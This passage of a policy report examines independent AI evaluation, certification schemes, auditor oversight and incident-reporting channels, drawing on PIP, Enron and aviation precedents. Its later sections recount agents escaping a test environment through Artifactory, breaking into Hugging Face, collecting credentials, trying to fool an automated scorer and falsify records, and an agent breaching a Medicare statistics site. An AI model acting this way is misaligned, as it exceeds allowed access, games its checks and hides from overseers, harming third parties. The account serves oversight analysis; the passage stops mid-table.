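Insurers have a direct reason to want accurate reports, because they pay when they underestimate a risk. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, German businesses combined inspection and insurance in an association that became the first of the TÜV safety-testing organisations. But an insurer's incentive extends only to the losses its policy covers. An insurer whose cover ends at $50 million loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, and nothing from a risk it has excluded. Insurers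 are therefore better candidates to pay for checks on everyday failures than on catastrophic ones.

**Random assignment** counters rating shopping because a developer can't choose a lenient evaluator or threaten to replace a strict one. Someone still has to fund the evaluations, and there must be enough competent evaluators to draw from. In Gujarat there were 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all certified for the same type of plant. Choosing at random between a specialist in biology and a specialist in deception would make little sense. AI programmes could begin by drawing at random from the evaluators qualified for a particular test, or by using the draw only for backchecks.

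Licensing evaluators without also assigning them to developers would do less. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposes a market of "independent verification organizations" that governments license to test AI companies. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on developers for revenue might start "rubber-stamping". Losing a licence would be a real penalty, so licensing raises *L*. But licensing has little effect on *q* if developers still choose among licensed firms, and the Gujarat auditors were officially certified too.

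**Public funding** makes evaluators less dependent on developers' money but exposes them to politics, as the changes at the American testing centre showed. Governments also sometimes rely on donors. Founders Pledge describes grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for evaluation work linked to enforcement of the EU's AI Act, and argues that the AI Office lacks the capacity to do this work alone. Such grants are useful as a temporary measure, but a regulator that depends on donated tests has less control over which rules it can enforce.

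Combining a levy, random backchecks and an outside body that assigns evaluators would come closest to what worked in Gujarat, but it would take legislation and time. Backchecks could start sooner, even where the developer pays the evaluator. The experiment can't show how well backchecks would work alone, but they would at least provide evidence of whether evaluators paid by developers report different results from those found on rechecking.

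### Skilled people and the revolving door

More money will help slowly if there are few people to hire. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. The work also needs more kinds of expertise than a small organisation can employ. In its guidelines, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, calls for specialists in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and for auditors to examine the incentives inside companies.

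METR has tried to widen its sources of staff. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), it recruited from leading PhD programmes, gave full-time jobs to some of its contractors and hired an experienced chief operating officer. But most people who have trained a frontier model did so at a frontier developer, so evaluators will keep recruiting from the companies they assess.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI for three years and left in 2022, partly because she thought the field needed a neutral organisation to develop evaluations. She told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Former staff like her know where a company keeps its records and which explanations sound implausible, but they may also have friends there or shares they can't yet sell.

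Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the problem goes well beyond individual careers. He mapped links between AI companies, wealthy investors, evaluators and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy and now heads Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that other critics have attacked evaluators over effective altruism.

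Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil billionaires funded charities that then set up the groups checking BP and Shell. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. It is a good test because it doesn't require proof that anyone acted dishonestly. But his map only shows connections, and he doesn't compare the findings of closely connected evaluators with those of others, so he can't establish that the ties have softened any report. The ties might even make some reports harsher, if a donor who fears an AI catastrophe prefers to fund people who share that fear.

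If universities, accounting firms and donor-funded nonprofits assessed the same model and reached similar conclusions from the same evidence, it would be harder to attribute the result to one movement or one funder. Such comparisons are difficult at present because there are few specialists.

Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. The rule for people leaving an evaluator is easier to justify, because the prospect of a well-paid job at the company under assessment could influence a report even if no money changes hands. A long ban on hiring from developers would do more harm, since it would exclude some of the few people who know how frontier training works. An evaluator could instead let these hires assess their former employer's competitors, but bar them from assessing the former employer for a year or two,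 and any company in which they still hold shares. Readers would still need to know who took part in each assessment, because competitors' share prices often move together and a former employee might enjoy embarrassing a rival.

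## What would a certificate for an AI system mean, and who checks the certifier?

Few buyers of an AI system will look up who evaluated it and where those people used to work, and many would rather see a certificate. A certificate's value depends on what the certifier examined and whether anyone would notice if the certifier did the job badly. The best-known certificate for AI covers how a company manages its work. Certifying how a product behaves is much harder, but European law will soon require outside certification for some AI systems.

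### Certifying the company: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, its management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. A company that wants a certificate goes through these steps:

1. It decides which parts of its business and which AI systems the certificate will cover.
2. It assesses the risks of those systems and their effects on people. It then goes through a list of 38 controls, such as recording where data came from, and either adopts each one or explains why it doesn't need it.
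3. It runs its procedures for a while, audits itself and has its managers review the results.
4. Auditors from a certification body read the documents and decide whether the company is ready for a full audit.
5. The auditors interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures.
6. The company corrects any serious failings. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.
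7. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter check, and carry out another full audit before renewing it.

The certificate is evidence that the company has procedures for managing its AI and that its staff generally follow them, but not that a particular model is accurate, fair or safe. The standard sets no maximum error rate, and the auditors don't have to test the model themselves.

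Suppose a company's rules require a bias test before every release but let a director approve exceptions. A recruitment model fails the test badly, but the director approves it and records her reasons. An auditor who finds the test result, the approval and the reasons on file may well conclude that the company followed its procedure.

In January 2025 Anthropic announced that Schellman, an accredited certifier, had certified its AI management system. A business customer could reasonably treat this as a sign of orderly management, but could not learn from it whether Claude helps people make weapons. Orderly management still matters. Boeing's failure to tell key FAA engineers about the change to MCAS was partly a failure of procedure, and a good auditor might catch something similar at an AI company.

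In July 2025 ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the certifiers themselves. It adds requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, including what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard* reports that the British standards body BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells these certificates itself, so it gains if customers distrust its cheaper rivals. But the concern is reasonable, because one certifier might spend two days on an audit and another two weeks, and buyers would see much the same certificate.

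### Which high-risk systems need an outside certifier in the EU?

The EU's AI Act counts an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as choosing between job applicants. AI also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and product law requires an outside check. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets requirements in areas such as data, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. A general-purpose model on its own doesn't need this assessment.

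A notified body is a certifier that a member state has designated to carry out these assessments. Only some high-risk systems have to go to one:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, including hiring, education and law enforcement | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
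| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

An employer that buys recruitment software will therefore usually rely on the provider's own declaration.

When a notified body assesses a biometric system, it examines the provider's quality-management system and the product's technical documents. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, the body must run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. After issuing the certificate, it carries out periodic audits.

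In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue that a certifier has to assess both the organisation and the product. They work for Germany's accreditation body but wrote in their own names. A single test can't establish how a system will behave if it keeps learning or if nobody can predict its outputs, so the certifier needs to know how the company would notice and respond to a change. Some older product laws require checks only on the product, but the EU's 2026 amendments aim to add the provider's other duties, including quality management, to those assessments.

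The same study found a gap in the definition of high-risk AI. AI in a regulated product falls under the high-risk rules only if the product needs an outside assessment, and most custom-made medical devices are exempt from one. A custom-made diagnostic program could therefore fall outside those rules even if a mistake could kill the patient. Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction.

#### Late standards and few certifiers

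A harmonised standard translates the Act's general requirements into technical ones. A provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

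The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. The first one supporting the Act appeared on 30 July 2026, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC. EN 18286 covers quality management, so even this standard is about how the company works. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents from the European AI committee and 35 in development. That total includes technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, so it greatly overstates how many standards a provider can use to comply with the Act.

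To save time, the standards bodies decided that a draft could skip its final formal vote if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would address comments from that consultation in the next version. The first certificates may therefore rest on a text with known faults.

Certifiers are behind schedule too. In March, the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first accredited certification body for biometric AI systems under the Act, after the Dutch accreditation council approved it. It did not announce that a member state had designated it as a notified body, which is a separate step. For comparison, Europe has 51 active notified bodies for medical devices.

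The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026, citing late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. It also lets notified bodies for certain regulated products assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the duties for such products begin, so these bodies will need a designation under the AI Act by then to continue the assessments.

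A provider that has sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the new date can also keep selling that model without certification, as long as the design stays the same. This spares providers from reassessing old products but gives them a reason to launch before the deadline.

### What TÜV Rheinland missed at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

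PIP's implants carried the European CE mark, and its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had assessed its quality-management system and its design file, which named an approved gel. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It did not inspect PIP's business records or have any implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that his staff had hidden the evidence before inspections. In 2013, a French court sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud.

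Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Schmitt lost her case in Germany.

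Other courts were less favourable to the certifier. In 2020 Germany's highest civil court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company said PIP had defrauded it too, which is true, but patients most need a certifier when the manufacturer is lying.

The EU changed the rules while these cases were going on. In 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits and compare the amount of approved raw material a manufacturer bought with the number of products it made. Under the medical-device law that took effect in 2021, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. National and Commission experts also jointly assess the notified bodies, which addresses another weakness, that a manufacturer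 can look for a lenient certifier anywhere in the EU. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with serious design flaws and found a certifier ready to approve it.

The AI Act repeats only part of this reform. It requires periodic audits of certified biometric systems but doesn't specify that they be unannounced, and it lets the notified body decide whether to run more tests during an audit. An AI provider could copy PIP's fraud by submitting one version of a model and selling another. A certifier could check for this by comparing digital fingerprints of the certified file and the file running on the provider's servers, much as an inspector could have compared PIP's gel purchases with its sales. The check would work best if it were unannounced.

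Stricter certification has also been slow. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a press release from a company that sells software to certifiers, cites a Commission survey in which 71% of notified bodies said a medical-device certificate takes more than 13 months. Most of that time is spent waiting for answers and corrections. A certificate for a frontier model would be out of date after a wait that long. From February 2027 the EU will set maximum times for medical-device assessments. A similar limit for AI would help only if there were enough qualified assessors to meet it.

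### How accreditation works

An accreditation body's assessors read a certifier's files, watch its auditors at work and return periodically. They can suspend or withdraw the accreditation if the certifier's standards slip. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, which operates as a non-profit public authority. These bodies review each other through a European network, according to Digital Magazin's *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung*.

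Accreditation also has to fit the task. The European network chose ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for notified bodies that assess biometric AI. A body accredited only to certify management systems might lack the skills to examine a product. The EU's 2026 regulation adds a list of codes for products, biometric uses and AI technologies, so a member state can limit a notified body to the systems it understands.

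Accreditation can exclude certifiers with untrained staff or obvious conflicts of interest, but it doesn't change who pays them. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reserves the term "third party" for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review. By that definition, a notified body hired by a manufacturer is a second party, however good its accreditation. Accreditors have limited time and may see only a small fraction of a certifier's decisions. After an accounting scandal, the United States created an agency that looks more closely at individual audits.

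### Enron and the inspection of auditors

The energy company Enron hid debts in partnerships that it kept off its accounts, and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The large accounting firms reviewed each other's quality controls in those years, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review around the time Enron went bankrupt.

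In 2002 Congress replaced this system of peer review with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its standards and budget. Compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB, so an accounting firm can't punish it by withholding payment. The same law banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

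The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years otherwise. Its inspectors select audits, mostly those with a higher risk of error, and read the auditor's working papers to check whether the evidence supported the opinion. In 2024 they found serious gaps in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

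In 39% of the inspected audits, the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been accurate. Inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But they were still finding this many failures more than 20 years after Enron, in a profession with detailed rules, exams and large fines. A newer profession of AI auditors would be unlikely to do better at first.

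The PCAOB can fine firms, bar individuals and cancel a firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm a record $25 million for widespread cheating on staff exams and false statements to investigators. KPMG's American firm had earlier cheated on PCAOB inspections by hiring a PCAOB employee, obtaining confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and improving the paperwork for some of them before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined that firm $50 million in 2019, partly for this. An AI oversight body would need to keep its planned inspections as secret as evaluators keep their test questions.

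Some evidence suggests that inspections improve audits. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and some in countries that did not. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries differed in other ways, so inspection may not explain the whole difference.

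The PCAOB's own position is not completely secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC, but the provision didn't survive in the Senate.

### An "auditor of auditors" for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar body for frontier AI. It would set standards for auditors, inspect their work, accredit them and withdraw accreditation from those that fail. It could also fine auditors or refer serious cases to other authorities. A government would have final approval of its standards, but the body would be a non-profit outside the civil service, partly so that it could pay enough to recruit people who understand the industry.

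One way to check a certifier would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would reveal more than reviewing the paperwork, because well-kept records can support a wrong conclusion, but it would cost about as much as the original audit. Repeating a few important steps from each audit would be cheaper and might catch most of the same faults.

To prevent capture by one government, several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members, and funding could come from different sources. Many board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. These protections are sensible, but a body that answers to several governments might struggle to agree on a standard. The United States and China, for example, would probably disagree about who should see an American developer's files.

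Withdrawing accreditation could also be difficult. When Andersen collapsed after Enron, its clients could move to four other large firms. But only a handful of organisations can audit a frontier AI developer, so removing one might leave nobody with the right expertise in biology or deception. The oversight body would therefore need milder penalties it could actually impose, such as fining a firm, barring the person responsible or requiring a second auditor on the firm's next few jobs.

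A law to create the body could take years. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, donors, investors and insurers start by funding public reports on audit quality, published at least quarterly. These reports could measure how often two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The AI evaluation field could also set up an accreditation programme, with a basic qualification and extra ones in subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Academic researchers could qualify and work as part-time auditors, which would ease the staff shortage.

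Auditors might also avoid the riskiest companies if one mistake could lead to a lawsuit for far more than their fee. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but they don't want to create cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. As the PIP cases show, a manufacturer that has committed fraud may have no money left, and its victims will then seek compensation from the certifier.

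### Britain's three options

The UK government considered a more gradual approach in its roadmap of September 2025. It found that some certificates of skill in AI assurance already existed, but that their quality was hard to judge and that no organisation accredited by UKAS issued them. It compared three ways to improve the market:

| Option | What someone would check | Main attraction | Main problem |
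|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Whether a person has the skills to do the work | Gives people a clear route into the field | Needs courses and exams that don't yet exist |
| Process certification | Whether a particular method, such as a bias audit, is sound | Makes different firms' work more consistent | Could fix a method in place before experts agree on it |
| Accreditation of firms | Whether an organisation is competent and impartial | Gives customers a recognised mark | Few technical standards to accredit firms against |

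The government chose to start with people. It promised a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics, identify the skills the job requires and later develop a certification or registration scheme, perhaps beginning with auditors. It left the other two options until the market matures, although UKAS was already running a pilot to accredit bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Process certification can also be slow and expensive, and the roadmap cites Common Criteria, where certification took six months to a year on average.

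Starting with skills makes sense because every other scheme needs skilled people, but a qualified auditor can still lack access to the model or depend on the client for future work. Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, standards or training, conclude that certifying professionals is "not a silver bullet". The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, but not on how much of each or who should certify auditors.

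AI auditors could also borrow methods from accountants. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), suggests that they could use ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work beyond financial accounts. ICAEW's members would gain work if auditors used the standard, and its head of technology policy acknowledges debate about whether the standard is sufficient. The standard can help an auditor plan the work and state a conclusion, but it can't provide a valid test for deception in a language model.

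### Is it too early to certify AI products?

Certification may do harm if the tests behind it don't measure what matters. Companies will put their effort into passing, and a certifier without a good test will tend to examine mostly documents. Some people Groves and colleagues interviewed felt that standards already narrow what assurance covers. TÜV SÜD, a certifier separate from TÜV Rheinland, says that few established procedures produce AI test results sound enough for conformity assessment. It said this while announcing a partnership to sell such tests, so it benefits from pointing out the shortage, but the delay in European standards suggests it is right.

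Suppose that 20 of every 100 systems submitted for certification have a serious fault, and that the test catches 60% of the faulty systems but wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Eight faulty systems and 72 sound ones receive certificates, so a buyer's risk of getting a faulty system falls from 20% to 10%. If developers learn the test and adjust their systems until it catches only 20% of the faulty ones, 16 faulty systems pass and the buyer's risk rises to 18%. The certificate is then almost useless, and a hospital that has cut back its own checks because of it may be worse off than before.

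Supporters of early schemes reply that nobody will train certifiers or pay for better tests until customers want certificates. Early boiler and electrical standards were crude too, and engineers improved them through use. But those engineers had frequent failures to learn from. A useless test for a rare catastrophe could stay in use for years because few failures would expose it.

Early certification is therefore easier to defend for ordinary, measurable performance than for catastrophic risk. A certifier could already state how often a particular version of a medical model missed a disease in a defined group of patients, and hospitals could report if the model did worse in use. When no current test can settle a question, such as whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, an evaluator should publish a dated report of what it tried and found instead of a certificate.

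## How do reports of incidents and flaws reach those who need them?

An evaluator's report describes how a model behaved when it was tested. People inside one company usually discover later failures, but those who could limit the damage often work elsewhere, perhaps at a competitor with the same weakness or at an organisation that an AI agent has broken into.

Other industries share information about incidents and flaws through four main channels. Staff report near misses confidentially, competitors warn each other, companies notify regulators as the law requires, and independent investigators work out what happened. Victims also need to be told, but none of these channels guarantees that.

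### How the channels work elsewhere

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has aviation experts but no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976.

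A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name and phone number on a detachable strip. Analysts read the report and may phone the sender with questions. NASA then returns the strip, keeps no record of the sender's identity and removes identifying details from the text before adding it to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or the manufacturer.

The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence, as long as the pilot acted inadvertently, reported within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. These reports can't show how common a mistake is, because reporting is voluntary, but a single report can reveal a confusing chart.

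Banks can warn their competitors about cyberattacks through an information sharing and analysis centre. The financial industry opened it in 1999, a year after President Clinton encouraged the industries that run critical infrastructure to set up such centres. A bank that detects an intrusion sends the centre technical clues, such as the attacker's internet address. The centre can remove the bank's name and forward the clues to other members, who search their own systems for them. A 2015 US law protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share such clues, although Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before temporarily renewing it.

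Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, a hospital or power company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after that. It therefore can't wait until it has gathered all the facts before sending the first warning.

People who find flaws in software use coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing. If many products share the flaw, a neutral coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all the makers. The deadline gives them a reason to hurry. (Independent AI researchers want a similar system for flaws in models.)

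When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It can demand records and is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose decisions may have contributed to the crash. The airline and the manufacturer lend it technical experts, but their lawyers and insurers can't take part, and the board alone decides the probable cause. Nobody can use its final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The board can't order changes, but the Transportation Department has to respond to its recommendations within 90 days.

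### What exists for AI

| Channel | Established model | Closest AI counterpart | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential near-miss reports | Aviation Safety Reporting System | None with a neutral recipient and limited immunity | – |
| Sharing among competitors | Banks' information-sharing centre | Frontier Model Forum agreement; planned US centre | Agreement in use; US centre announced in 2025 |
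| Mandatory notice | NIS2 | California's SB 53; EU AI Act | In force, but reports are mostly confidential |
| Independent investigation | NTSB | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | One investigation, by invitation |
| Notice between governments | Military hotlines | US-China incident channel | Agreed, with no reported use |

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share signs that Chinese competitors were copying their models. This shows that the channel can work, although it's much easier for a company to report an outsider's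 attack than its own failure.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. Such a centre could pass warnings to the banks, hospitals and power companies that use AI. The forum's agreement doesn't include these organisations.

Legal duties to report differ in what they cover and how quickly a company has to act:

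| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public-safety authority if the danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
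| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | A new state office | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |

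It's hard to tell how much companies use these channels. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, and its first anonymised annual summary isn't due until 2027.

#### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first tried to set up an emergency channel for AI in 2024, at talks in Switzerland. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Interest revived in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

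On 25 September the White House announced an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The Chinese government announced the same agreement a day later but used the term AI (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

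The US and Chinese governments haven't published a threshold for using their planned AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warning but produce many more calls.

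Triolo also said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. He is probably right, because a government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about. In the Hugging Face breach, even the company whose agents carried out the attack took a week to discover it.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They got out through Artifactory, a program OpenAI ran to supply its agents with software packages. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

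| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave each other notes in Artifactory and, by 26 May, use it to reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run doesn't need to stop. |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI takes that copy offline and reports the flaw to the program's maker, JFrog. |
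| 7–8 July | Cyber tests resume, and agents reach the internet through a different flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and download four private code repositories. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the breach. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach has affected its own data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to Hugging Face passwords and keys that its agents had collected. |
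| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports. |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The two companies had been investigating the same attack, OpenAI from its source and Hugging Face from its target.

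The longest delay was inside OpenAI. Eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation in late May and the public notice. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI said that even after the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the messages between agents were.

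Confidential near-miss reporting might have helped here. A researcher who saw agents reaching the internet in May could have told a neutral body, whose analysts would have had about six weeks before the breach to look for similar reports from other teams and companies. But NASA can't ground an aircraft, and a similar body for AI might not have had the power to stop a test. Its warning would have had to reach someone at OpenAI who did.

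Sharing information among companies could have saved a few days after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside account that the agents used for storage. If the investigators had these clues by 16 July and had circulated them through a sharing centre that day, OpenAI could have searched its records for them then instead of making the connection on 20 July. Hugging Face was not among the companies that signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement in 2025.

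Coordinated disclosure was fast. JFrog heard about the first flaw within about a day of OpenAI finding that agents had taken over Artifactory, but two days later the agents were using another flaw. This kind of report helps the maker repair a program, but it doesn't normally warn anyone else that agents are trying to get out.

Mandatory notice would have done little for Hugging Face, which knew about the attack before OpenAI did. It's unclear whether SB 53 applied. Nobody was hurt, so the most relevant part of its definition of a reportable incident concerns models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. The agents did try to falsify their records, but OpenAI could argue that this didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the law's 15-day reporting period had started on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI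 told the public.

#### What the outside investigators could see

On 29 July, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about what the agents had done, how they reasoned and whether they hid it. For the first visit, which was supposed to last two days, OpenAI supplied about 285 selected records of agents' actions and reasoning. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. They eventually reviewed about 1,300 records and estimated that the agents in them were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

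Wijk and colleagues also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Wijk's team took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't access either.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. But in a later 91-page report, Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. A developer that thought the agents were after the answers might hide the answers better but do nothing to protect the scorer.

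The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a description of the investigation's main terms.

The agreed scope was also narrow. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. An NTSB investigator, by contrast, would not need an airline's permission to ask about an earlier flight. The scope covered 26 June to 13 July, though Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described a shorter period, starting on 7 July.

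On 28 July, the day before it agreed the questions with OpenAI, METR called for deeper investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A narrow first investigation is still useful because it can give the public basic facts sooner, but it shouldn't be the only one.

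### The Australian Medicare breach

An earlier incident fell outside the period the investigators covered. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what happened next.

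| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data. |
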